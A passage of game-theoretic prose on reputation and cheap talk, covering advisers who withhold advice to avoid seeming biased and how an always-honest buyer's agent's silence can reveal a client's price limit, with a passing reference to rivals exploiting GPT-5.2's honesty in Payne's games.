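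An honest adviser who wants to be heard in future therefore has a reason to withhold advice that would make them look biased, as a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba might have done for fear of seeming soft on communism. In an earlier version of the model, Morris (1997) lets the importance of each decision vary at random and finds that the advice conveys no information when the current decision matters little enough. So low-stakes statements can be poor evidence about friends as well as enemies. A rival, unlike Morris's adviser, does not share the listener's interests. But a bluffer would also claim to be strong, so a strong state that cares about its reputation may be similarly tempted to understate its strength.

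Finally, others can exploit a speaker because they know it is honest, as GPT-5.2's rivals did in Payne's open-ended games. Suppose everyone knows that a buyer's agent never lies but may decline to answer. A client with a limit of $400 would want the agent to say so. Once the agent discloses such limits, sellers take silence as a sign of a higher one, so a client with a limit of $420 also does better if the agent discloses it. The same reasoning applies to each higher limit, until only the client with the highest limit has nothing to gain from disclosure, and sellers can infer that limit from the agent's silence. The agent can avoid this by never discussing limits, but then it can't use its reputation for honesty to get a client with a low limit a lower price.
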